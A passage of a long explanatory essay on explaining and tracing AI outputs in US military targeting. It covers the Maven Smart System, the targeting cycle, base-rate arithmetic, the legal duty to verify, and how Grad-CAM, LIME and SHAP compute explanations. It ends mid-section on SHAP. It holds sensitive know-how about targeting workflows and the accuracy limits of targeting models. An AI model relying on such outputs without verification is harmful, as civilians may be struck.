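# Explaining and Tracing Military AI Recommendations, for Operators and for Investigators

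## How AI recommendations reach a commander, and what explaining and tracing them mean

Armed forces use software called decision support systems to help people decide what to attack, when, and with which weapon. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) defines these systems broadly, as model-based procedures that process data and judgements to assist people at different levels of the chain of command. Such systems have existed for decades. A program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed counts as one, and anyone with the formula can check its answer. Many newer systems contain models that have learned statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and these models have no readable formula. A person still makes the decision, which separates these systems from autonomous weapons, but the information that person sees is now often a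 model's output, such as a labelled object, a ranked list or a paragraph of summary.

That creates two practical problems. Before a strike, someone needs grounds for acting on the output or rejecting it. After a strike that went wrong, as when US forces hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, someone else has to work out what the system produced, what data it used, and what people did with the output. The first is a problem of explanation and the second is mostly one of tracing. Knowing how a target moves through a headquarters helps show how they differ.

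### One target, from sensor to strike

The United States publishes its targeting process in some detail, mainly in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). It describes a cycle of six phases, which can overlap: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of possible weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. In an invented example, analysts suspect that a warehouse near a port holds anti-ship missiles.

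Before anyone looks at the warehouse, the commander issues guidance on which kinds of target matter most, what counts as identification, and who else may validate targets. A satellite then photographs the port, and an analyst or an image model picks out suspiciously shaped trucks in the yard.

Analysts next give the warehouse an identifier and open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the imagery, intelligence and legal notes on one target. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes rules for citing sources in these folders, which have to show that a building is, for example, a weapons cache and not a general store. Folders draw on the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the authoritative national store of target intelligence under the 2018 doctrine. The MIDB also holds the target lists, and its data replicates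 continuously between hundreds of nodes on several networks.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) restricts who can change the database. An account with a producer code can create records in its own part of the database or propose changes elsewhere, but only the "responsible producer" for a subject can create, update or delete the entries that experts have validated. This protects the data from careless edits, but an analyst who notices an outdated entry for the warehouse may have to file a change request and wait for another organisation to act on it.

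Next comes target vetting, in which the intelligence agencies check whether the warehouse really is what the folder claims. Vetting is optional in the 2018 doctrine. The commander asks for it where the risk of mischaracterisation is high or where a site may have both military and civilian uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and take analysts away from the hard cases. The agencies' reply is meant to make the uncertainty plain. It does not bind the commander, who may still attack. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights a warning, printed in bold in the 2016 standards, that careless target development can in extreme cases do the United States and its allies strategic harm.

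In validation, a separate check, staff ask whether striking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire. They also check the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as schools and hospitals. If the warehouse passes, it joins a list of valid targets, with or without restrictions on how to attack it. One of the force's components, usually air, land or maritime, can then nominate it for a particular period, and staff merge the nominations into one draft list, ranked by priority. The draft may well hold more targets than the force can reach, so staff draw a cut line to mark how far down the list they expect the force to get.

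Specialists then match a weapon to the building. Their models estimate each weapon's likely effect from the building's size, shape and hardness, the damage the commander wants, and the height and angle of delivery. Trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property, using a method that the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) builds around five basic questions. Doctrine forbids a purely mechanical decision based on this estimate, and if the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. A legal adviser must be immediately available throughout, and commanders at every level should consult one.

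The commander approves, rejects or changes the draft list, and orders go out to the units. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the unit's planners to receive the reasoning that linked the target to the desired effect, because planners plan a task better when they know why they have it. The US military therefore already expected its human analysts to pass their reasons down the chain of command before learned models were involved.

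Before release, crews and staff check again that the target is where they think it is and still matters. If it becomes apparent that the warehouse is no longer a lawful objective, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage and may recommend a second strike. If their reports are machine-readable, they can update the databases automatically, so the next cycle uses the conclusions of the previous one as data.

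This process is for planned targets. If the missiles had turned up unexpectedly on a moving truck, the headquarters would have used dynamic targeting, a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) that usually runs within the current 24-hour period. The same general standards of diligence apply, though staff may know less about the target when they strike it. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete the whole sequence alone, with much less coordination.

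### Where the Maven Smart System comes in

In 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff described a patchwork of tools, none of which automated the whole of this process. They encouraged commanders to automate more of it but warned against relying on automation for targeting expertise. They gave the example of weather data, which can pass from machine to machine and reach someone who does not know its weaknesses or whether a forecaster has looked at it. That person may then weigh the risks of a strike using expired information.

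The Maven Smart System has since taken over much of the patchwork. Project Maven began in April 2017 with the narrow aim of applying computer vision to drone video that people had been watching. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the footage had passed four million hours by 2019. Google worked on the project at first but did not renew its contract after a staff protest in 2018. The data company Palantir makes the current interface. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a book on the project, described it in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) as a kind of Google Earth for war, a map with white dots, each with its elevation, coordinates, what stands there and whether it is friend or foe. She said the system had more than 25,000 accounts across every US combatant command, and reported a plan to give it steady funding from Congress by the end of September 2026.

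Public reports describe AI being used at several points on the warehouse's route. It detects objects in imagery and helps move those detections towards a decision. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report by Lyngaas from May 2026, describes a demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, sent potential targets from the map into a workflow for commanders. Stanley said people had previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Manson reports that AI is also used in selecting targets and pairing them with weapons. Lyngaas's unnamed sources said language models such as Anthropic's Claude had sifted data and flagged potential targets in Iran.

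None of these accounts puts a model in the legal review or the approval, but models could still influence both, because they may have helped to fill the folder that the lawyer and the commander work from.

Speed is the system's selling point. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led US Central Command, said that it could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel, so this is not the time each person had per target. In a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, and assuming twelve-hour days, that is about five minutes per target. Sankar was speaking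 for the vendor and did not say which of the steps above he was counting.

### Three kinds of model

What an operator can learn about an output depends on the kind of model that produced it, and a product like Maven can contain at least three kinds.

An image detector takes in pixels and returns boxes, each with a confidence score and a label that can come only from a fixed list. In an early case Manson describes, Microsoft found finer categories too hard, with objects sometimes only three pixels across, and settled for two, people and vehicles. A box marked "person" does not help tell a fighter from a child, which is the distinction the law requires. Manson stresses that the detectors have improved since.

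A ranking or fusion model works on records instead of pixels. It might combine the detector's label with an intercepted call, the warehouse's category in the database and the commander's priorities, then return one merged picture or one score. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the US National Security Agency's Skynet program reportedly used Pakistani phone metadata to score each person's likelihood of being a courier for terrorist groups. A mistake in any input can change such a score, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which input was responsible.

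A language model takes in text and produces text. It can condense fifty reports on the port into a paragraph, answer a question about them, or draft several plans of attack. Its outputs don't come from a fixed list, and they read like an analyst's prose. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) are uneasy about demonstrations in which one chat assistant identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to a vehicle. Talking to it feels like talking to a companion, and they expect operators to use it for tasks nobody has tested it on.

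Systems can also be grouped by purpose. Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish systems that describe what is there, predict, or recommend an action. Any of the three kinds of model might serve more than one of these purposes. Prediction deserves the most suspicion. Probasco and colleagues point out that even weather, which obeys well-understood physics, is predictable only a week or so ahead, and an enemy's choices are much harder to predict.

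Vendors combine the models. The detector's label becomes one input to the ranking, and a language model may write up the result. Explaining that text may not explain the original label. Different companies may also make different parts of the system. Manson says that Palantir makes Maven's interface while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others make the AI, so the engineer who could explain a label may not work for the company whose interface displays it.

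### Five questions about one output

The terms for explaining and tracing AI recommendations are used loosely. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, uses "traceability" to cover understanding how a result came about, explanation methods, developers' general grasp of the system, logging, auditing, and the question of who is responsible for a wrong decision. That is reasonable as a checklist for designers, but too coarse for finding out what went wrong with a particular strike, because any one of these can fail while the others hold. Five narrower terms, each tied to a question, work better.

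An *explanation* is an account of why a system produced one output and not another. The white paper illustrates this with a mock-up in which a submarine's classifier scores a boat as neither clearly military nor clearly civilian. Heat maps laid over the picture show that the harpoon on the bow raised the military score, and the operator can see that the boat is a fishing vessel. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and it can be convincing without being faithful.

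*Transparency* concerns the system in general: how it works, what data it was trained on, and where it fails. Probasco and colleagues describe a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston and could not be expected to do as well in Germany, where the landscape looks different. Someone can know this about the model and still not know why it marked a particular building as flooded.

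*Traceability* is the ability to establish what a recommendation came from and who handled it. Tracing the warehouse's score means following it back to the satellite image, the database entry, the model's version and settings, and the people involved along the way. The provenance of a piece of data is the record of its origin, date and handling. The audit log records, in time order, what the system received, produced and displayed, and what people then did.

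An *audit* checks whether people followed the procedure, such as whether a certified person estimated the civilian harm and whether the right commander approved the strike. A strike on the wrong building can still pass an audit. For example, vetting is optional, so a commander who skipped it may have broken no rule.

*Accountability* means that someone must answer for the decision and that someone else can make them do so. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not the software. This identifies who must answer, but it doesn't provide the facts needed to judge them.

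### A false entry and an inexplicable label

Two invented cases show how far explanation and tracing can come apart.

In the first, a ranking model puts the warehouse near the top of the day's list. The operator asks why, and the system gives a breakdown: six tenths of the score come from the building's database category, "munitions storage", three tenths from the trucks in the yard, and the rest from its distance to known launch sites. Suppose the breakdown is faithful, so that deleting the category would lower the score by exactly that much. But the navy left the building five years ago, a food wholesaler whose trucks carry rice moved in, and nobody filed a request to change the database entry. The commander correctly understands why the model ranked the building so high, but is about to bomb a food warehouse. A better explanation method would not help, because the model had no information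 about what the building stores other than the outdated entry. Showing the date of the entry's last review beside the category might have helped.

In the second case, an image detector marks a missile launcher at the edge of a wood. The log is complete, with the video frame, the time, the sensor, the model version, the confidence of 0.91, the operator's two clicks, and the commander's approval eleven minutes later. After the strike, the launcher is found to have been a timber lorry with a crane. Engineers rerun the same model on the same frame and get the same label and score. The network may have mislabelled the lorry because of the crane, or because most launchers in its training images stood beside trees. The engineers try several methods to explain the error, get conflicting results, and give up. An investigator can establish who saw what and who approved it, to the second, but nobody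 can say whether the detector will make the same mistake at the next wood. Only further tests or a different model would change that, not more logging.

### Who needs to know what, and how soon

The people involved with a target need different things from the system and have very different amounts of time, only a few of which are given in published sources. Dynamic targeting usually falls within the current 24 hours. Manson describes an episode in Ukraine in which 18 minutes passed between the American tip about a Russian mobile missile launcher and the Ukrainian hit. The Pentagon was still investigating the Minab strike in May 2026, more than two months afterwards. The other times in the table are rough estimates based on how the process is structured.

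| Person | What they need to know | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, who works the system | Whether the object is what the label claims; how old the image and the database entry are; what does not fit | Seconds to minutes for a dynamic target, hours or days for a planned one |
| Commander, who authorises the strike | What the case for the target rests on; what doubts the analysts have; the expected civilian harm; which checks nobody made | Minutes for a dynamic target, a staff briefing for a planned one |
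| Legal adviser | What the building's use is now; whether it is on the no-strike list; which facts come only from a model | Minutes to hours, sometimes days |
| Engineer, who builds or maintains the model | Where the model fails; which version and settings were running; whether an error will recur | Months before fielding, days once a fault appears |
| Investigator, who later establishes what happened | What each of the others saw and did, and from which data; whether relying on it was reasonable | Weeks to months |

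The legal adviser's first item is a matter of law as well as record-keeping. In US doctrine, a building such as a school or a shop becomes a military objective when enemy forces use it and attacking it offers a definite military advantage, and it may stop being one when they leave. The age of a database entry is therefore part of the legal case for the strike. In the food-store example, a lawyer who saw the score and its faithful breakdown but no dates would have lacked the most important fact.

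The investigator's central question is one that Gary Corn, a former deputy legal adviser to the country's top military officer, put to Lyngaas: "Was it reasonable or unreasonable to rely on the intelligence", and on any AI output that went into it? To answer it, the investigator needs the model's output and a record of the screen as the operator saw it, including which warnings it showed or left out. The investigator may have months for this, but can only work with what the system saved during the operator's few minutes. If the screen showed a confidence score that nobody stored, rerunning the model may recover it, provided that the same version and inputs survive, but a rerun can't show whether the operator scrolled down far enough to see the score.

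## Why a commander might need reasons and not only a reliable system

Whether a commander reasonably relied on an AI output depends on what the commander should know before acting on it. One view is that the commander must be able to understand why the system picked this target. The opposing view is that a good record in testing is enough, since commanders already act on radar tracks and analysts' judgements without knowing exactly how they were produced. The first view starts from a duty in the law of war.

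### The duty to verify

The main legal text is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible beforehand to verify that the particular target is a military objective. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a headquarters with three days must check more than a crew with three minutes. Obeying the law therefore requires information, a point that *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (Corn, 2026) puts first. Target vetting, which is optional under US doctrine, is one way to meet the duty, but a commander who skips it must still verify the target somehow.

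If it is unclear whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object for military action, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not. The article gives places of worship, houses and schools as examples of such objects. It sets no percentage for doubt, so a model's score of 0.8 does not by itself settle whether there is still doubt in the legal sense.

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but has never ratified it, and neither has Iran. Both must still follow customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the rules on the conduct of hostilities are in both the Protocol and customary law, and that the customary rules also cover civil wars. *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists the customary rules that match Article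 57, including Rule 16, the duty to verify. A US commander therefore has this duty even though the United States has not ratified the Protocol.

The presumption in Article 52(3) is less firmly established in customary law than in the Protocol. For years the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that the presumption was part of customary law. A July 2023 revision told commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective.

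For war at sea and in the air, the Protocol requires "all reasonable" precautions instead of all feasible ones. The *Tallinn Manual*, an experts' guide to the law of cyber warfare, notes that the US Commander's Handbook uses the same phrase. But the feasibility standard covers attacks from the sea or the air on targets on land, such as a ship's missile strike on a building.

### From the duty to the demand for reasons

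The argument for explanation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective.
2. Verifying a claim takes grounds that the person responsible can assess.
3. A bare output, such as the label "missile launcher" with a score of 0.91, gives the commander no such grounds.
4. So a bare output cannot carry the decision to attack.

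The second premise has support from military ethics as well as law. *Peering Inside Black Box*, published in the Australian defence journal The Forge, points out that Australian doctrine expects commanders to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public. That is hard for a commander who can't explain the system's conclusion. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, from the campaign group Article 36, goes further and calls for a legal requirement that autonomous weapons be explicable, which would rule out some designs.

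The conclusion applies only to an output used alone. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report the ICRC commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, opens with observations that make the same distinction. Relying solely on one system's output for a legal assessment, such as whether an object is a military objective, is "unlikely to satisfy" the duty to assess all available information. The argument does not rule out a commander using an unexplained label alongside a recent photograph and a report from someone on the ground.

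The third premise is the weak one. A system's record is also a ground, and a commander can assess it.

### Radar, dogs and analysts

Few officers could explain how radar distinguishes an aircraft from a flock of birds. They trust it because engineers tested it and it has worked before. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* describes the traditional view that states should not acquire unlawful weapons, so commanders can have confidence in the weapons they are issued. According to the article, states can be expected to treat the trustworthiness of AI as a matter of degree, with the required level depending on what the system does and the consequences of failure.

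In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher who writes on autonomous weapons, proposes that soldiers should think of themselves as handlers of opaque systems, as they would be with dogs, and not simply as users. A dog handler does not know how the dog's brain turns a smell into an alert, but learns through training when to believe the dog. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, similarly argue that people of good character and judgement can use an opaque system responsibly if they have "minimal sufficient knowledge" of its functions. They cite a 2024 article by Wood as critical of explainable AI in the military.

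The best example offered against requiring explanations is a system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. Nobody could have predicted the error, and nobody can explain it. But a person reviews the video, sees that the man has no weapon, and takes no further action. The reviewer needed the footage, the time to watch it and the authority to overrule the system, but not an explanation.

The demand for reasons is hardest to defend when AI is compared with human analysts. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, considers the demand for explainable AI alongside the limits of human deliberation. An experienced analyst may recognise a launcher at a glance and make up the reasons afterwards. If a commander is allowed to act on that judgement, it seems odd to demand more of software with a better record.

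These comparisons support using an unexplained output as a lead, but they give weaker support for acting on it alone. When a dog alerts at a suitcase, someone opens the suitcase. An analyst has to cite sources in the target folder, and a commander can ask what else the object might be or whether anyone has looked at it this month. The analyst can answer these questions even if they don't know how they recognized the object, but a detector that returns only a box and a score doesn't provide that information.

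Air defence crews sometimes fire on what a machine shows them, with little time to check. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and van Engers, 2021) describes how a Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One of the main causes was that its developers had not looked carefully enough for its weaknesses during design, so the operators did not know about them. Although radar and missiles rest on well-understood physics, the crew's trust was misplaced because nobody had told them when not to rely on the system.

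Wood also thinks reliability is not enough. He borrows a distinction from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman between performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A system might find and hit enemy vehicles every time but never take account of the civilians next to them. Proportionality, the rule against civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, often requires an attacker to spare a target that the weapon could easily destroy. Wood adds that peacekeepers may have good reason to distrust a lethal drone that a unit in a conventional war trusts, because their mission is different.

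A reliability figure therefore always has to be stated for a specific task. With a detector that has a perfect record on trucks, the commander would know that there is a truck in the yard, but not who uses the yard or who is asleep in the building behind it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of a slide in which militaries substitute "probabilistic outputs for qualitative judgments" that the law requires. No improvement in the detector would fix that, because detecting trucks is a different task from making those judgments.

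### Why half the alerts of a 95% detector can be false

Even when a detector is suited to the question, such as whether an object is a missile launcher, its record can mislead because of the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the detector scans.

A detector that finds 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects can still be wrong in half of its alerts. If it scans 1,000 objects around a port and 50 are real targets, it flags on average 47.5 of the targets and 47.5 of the other 950 objects, for 95 alerts in total.

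In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *s* the share of targets the detector finds, and *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags, the chance that an alert is real is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The detector stays the same in every row of this table, and only the surroundings change:

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
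|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 49.75 | 9% |

If testers had used equal numbers of launchers and harmless trucks, they would have seen the results in the first row. A commander searching a city might see those in the third. The detector could truthfully be called "95% accurate" at the port, since it is right about 950 of the 1,000 objects, but a broken detector that never flagged anything would also be right about 950. To make 99 in 100 alerts real at the port while still finding 95% of the targets, the designers would have to cut the share of harmless objects wrongly flagged from 5% to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

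By these figures, the detector is useful for narrowing a search from 1,000 objects to 95, but anyone who struck on every alert would, on average, hit as many harmless objects as real targets. A headquarters can use these figures for alerts as a class to decide how many people it needs to check the alerts.

### What the figures leave open for one target

A commander has to decide about one alert, and the 50% is an average over alerts that may differ greatly. Suppose 40 of the 95 alerts at the port came from the edge of a wood, where only 8 were real, and the other 55 came from open ground. Then 20% of the woodland alerts are real, compared with about 72% of those on open ground. A commander who applied the overall figure to an alert beside the trees would greatly overestimate the chance that it was real.

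A commander can learn what the detector's errors depend on in two ways. Testers can break down their results by surroundings and tell the operators. Or an explanation can show that the detector is responding to trees, so the operator knows to distrust it near a wood even if nobody ran that test. (How explanations are computed, and when they are wrong about the model, is a separate problem.) Those who emphasize reliability and those who emphasize explanation want much the same information here, but differ over where to get it.

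An explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps the operator tell real alerts from false ones. Suppose the explanations look sensible to an operator for 90% of the real alerts and 60% of the false ones. If the operator keeps only the alerts with sensible-looking explanations, about 43 real and 28 or 29 false alerts remain, and the share of real ones rises from 50% to 60%. If explanations look sensible equally often for both kinds, the share stays at 50%, though the operator may well feel more confident.

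In this example, a second, independent source would do much better than the explanation, because it would add new evidence instead of going back over what the detector already had. If another sensor with the same error rates checks all 95 alerts, about 45 real ones and two or three false ones survive, so 95% of what remains is real. But this calculation assumes that the two sensors make their mistakes independently. A second model trained on the same pictures might mistake the same timber lorry for a launcher, and two reports copied from the same database entry provide only one report's worth of evidence.

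Requiring explanations can also reduce accuracy. Kwik and van Engers accept that opaque models often perform better on the complicated tasks militaries care about, and that the difference could in principle save lives. Suppose the port used a simpler model that people can inspect, but which finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 8% of everything else. It would give 45 correct alerts and 76 false ones. Its explanations would have to help staff reject 28 or 29 false alerts, without rejecting a real one, to match the opaque model's number of false alerts. It would also miss five targets instead of two or three. Explanations can also compromise secrecy, since an enemy who obtained them could learn how to fool the model. These drawbacks don't justify refusing explanation in general, but anyone who insists on it has to show that it catches enough errors to make up for the ones it introduces.

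### Maven's published accuracy

Few real accuracy figures are public. The best known come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated after the Minab strike. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

These numbers are old, and Manson reports that the detectors have since improved. They also omit the rate of wrongful flags and the share of real targets in the scene, both of which the base-rate calculation needs to work out how many of Maven's alerts were false. They are not a rate of mistaken strikes, because people reviewed the detections.

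The drop in accuracy in bad weather is more useful to an operator than the average accuracy. The operator can look at the weather and discount the output accordingly, without knowing how the network works. Explanation adds little where the conditions that cause errors are known and visible.

A model's confidence scores often don't match its accuracy. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Military Times reports that Daniel Simpson, then a major general in Air Force intelligence, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The model produces the confidence score as well as the label, and both can be wrong at once. A commander who treats a score of 0.91 as a 91% chance that the label is correct is assuming that somebody has checked such scores against results in similar conditions.

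### Where testing stops

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a product performs satisfactorily for a given time under specified conditions. In war, the enemy tries to change those conditions. UNIDIR (2021), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warns that autonomous systems will not always perform in the field as they did in tests, and that some failures are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". The ICRC gives the same warning about decision-support systems, and adds that enemy deception can quickly make training data obsolete.

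The whaling boat example in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* shows what reasons can add in such a case. The boat seems to be of a type unknown to the classifier, so its record on familiar ships is of little use here. The heat map for the military label highlighted the harpoon, and the operator knew what a harpoon on a whaling boat is for. The white paper concludes that explanation enables the user to take responsibility for the decision. That conclusion seems hasty, because the operator also had a clear picture and the relevant knowledge. With a blurred picture, the same heat map might have made the military label more convincing.

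Holland Michel (2020) argues in *The Black Box, Unlocked* that an AI system should do what people expect of it, and do so "for intelligible reasons". The second requirement partly supports the first, because a commander who knows why a system works can predict when it will stop working. For example, a detector that finds launchers because they usually stand beside trees will do well until the enemy parks them in a street, and its score gives no warning of the change.

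Reasons also matter because a system's recommendation, unlike a dog's alert, can combine several claims. According to the ICRC, a complex system may merge several analyses into one output where people used to check each step, leaving the user only to decide whether to trust the system. For the warehouse in the earlier example, "strike this first" combines claims about what the building is, who uses it and how much it matters. A commander may have good grounds to trust the first claim and none to trust the second, but a single reliability figure for the whole recommendation doesn't show that difference. Breaking the recommendation into separate claims lets a person check each one, even if nobody can explain how the image model recognised the trucks.

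Kwik and van Engers often favour explanation, and they argue that a fully opaque weapon could put a state in breach of the law. The rules on attacks depend on what harm an attacker expects and what advantage it anticipates, and a commander can't form those expectations about a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee. They accept that the law doesn't require perfect accuracy, since no weapon has ever had it. Yet they write that pushing for interpretation at the moment of attack would probably not be reasonable or efficient. A commander with lives at stake has no time to audit an algorithm. They want the interpreting done during design and testing, and the results passed on as instructions about where the system fails and when not to use it. The commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the system will behave in the situation at hand.

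That is close to Wood and Rebera's minimal sufficient knowledge. But Kwik and van Engers were writing about physical weapons and explicitly excluded software that supports tactical decisions. Their point about time is strong for a weapon already on its way to a target. It is much weaker for a planned strike, where staff may have days and can reasonably be expected to ask why the warehouse is on the list.

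Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, asks whether a commander must know how each node of a system connects, and finds no agreement on how much understanding is enough. She also reports a criticism that much explanation research offers only an "ersatz understanding", because it builds a simple approximation of a complicated model and explains the approximation. If that is right, a commander could formally meet a requirement for reasons and still know little about why the system chose a target.

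The third premise is therefore too strong. A bare output gives a commander some grounds if the system has a good record on the same kind of question in similar conditions. At the port, those grounds amounted to an even chance, which is enough to justify sending a drone for another look but far from enough to justify an attack. A second source, a breakdown of the recommendation, or an explanation of the label may provide the additional grounds needed, and the second source is usually the most valuable. If none of these is available and the object is a house or a school, Article 52(3) requires the commander to presume that it is civilian.

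## How explanations of image and ranking models are computed, and when they mislead

In the invented case of the timber lorry, engineers tried several methods to explain why a detector had labelled it a missile launcher, and got conflicting results. This can happen even when nobody makes a mistake, because the methods compute different things. One marks the regions of the picture that raised the score, another builds a simple imitation of the model, and another looks for a change that would have reversed the output. Language models can write out reasons, though these may be unreliable. An image detector or a ranking model returns only a label or a number, so separate software has to produce the explanation, which can misrepresent how the model works.

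### Heat maps

A heat map colours a picture according to how much each region contributed to a label. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe a widely used recipe for convolutional networks, image models that slide small pattern filters across a picture. By its last convolutional layer, such a network has turned the picture into a stack of small grids. Each grid records where one kind of pattern turned up, such as long tubes or foliage. Grad-CAM works out how much each grid mattered to the label and then adds the grids together:

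αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Here y is the network's raw score for the label, Aₖ is one of the grids, and Z is the number of cells in it. The derivative is how fast the score would rise if the pattern were slightly stronger in cell (i, j). Its average over all cells is the grid's weight, αₖ. The second line multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the results. ReLU then replaces every negative value in the sum with zero.

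Suppose the detector that mislabelled the lorry had a tube grid with a weight of 0.6, a foliage grid with a weight of 0.4 and a log grid with a weight of −0.5. A cell on the crane, with a tube value of 2 and a log value of 1, comes to 0.7. A cell among the trees, with a foliage value of 3, comes to 1.2, so the trees are brighter on the map than the vehicle, which gives the operator a reason to doubt the label. A cell on the load, with a log value of 3, comes to −1.5. ReLU turns this into zero, so the map doesn't show the logs, which were the best evidence that the vehicle was not a launcher.

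Grad-CAM needs only one run of the network forwards and part of a run backwards. Selvaraju and colleagues put this at about a tenth of the computation needed by methods that cover up parts of the picture in turn. But the map it produces is a coarse grid. In two common networks of the time, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covered a square about 16 pixels wide in a standard 224-pixel picture. The objects in Maven's early drone footage, sometimes only three pixels across, would have been too small to make out within a single cell.

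A heat map also shows which parts of an image the network relied on, but not how it used them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a husky photograph whose map for "Siberian husky" looks sensible but is essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first map would probably think it a good explanation. The German mock-up with the whaling boat handles this better because it displays a separate map for each candidate label.

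### Imitating the model around one case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works without access to the model's internals. For an image, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with one weight per patch, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The few patches with the largest weights are the explanation. For a ranking model, LIME alters the fields of a record instead.

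In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is its closeness to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The first term measures how badly g imitates f near this one input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how good the imitation is. That would be worth having on a targeting screen, since the weights look equally tidy whether the imitation is good or bad.

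The most persuasive example in the LIME paper is a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The problem was not visible in the accuracy figure, but anyone could see it once the words were highlighted.

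A readable explanation is harder to get when the cause is not in any one patch of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that calls pictures "retro" because they are sepia-toned, and greying out patches can't reveal that reason. A detector that responds to haze across the whole frame would be hard to explain for the same reason.

LIME can also be slow. On a laptop in 2016, it took under three seconds to explain an output from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies. Explaining one label from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. Hardware has improved a great deal since, but an explanation built from many runs of a model will always take many times as much computation as the original output. In the Ukrainian episode that Manson describes, ten minutes would have been more than half the time between the tip and the hit.

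### Dividing a score between its causes

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base their method, SHAP, on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a prize among players who won it together. The features of the input are the players and the model's score is the prize. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

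The sum covers every set S of features other than i, where s is the number of features in S, n is the total number of features, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S. It equals the average rise in the score when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

A hypothetical model has two features, a heat signature and a database entry that reads "listed military site". Its score is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with the heat signature alone, 0.2 with the listing alone, and 0.8 with both. The heat signature adds 0.2 if it is included first and 0.6 if it is included second, so its share is the average, 0.4. The listing adds 0.1 if first and 0.5 if second, so its share is 0.3. The two shares and the starting value of 0.1 add up to 0.8.

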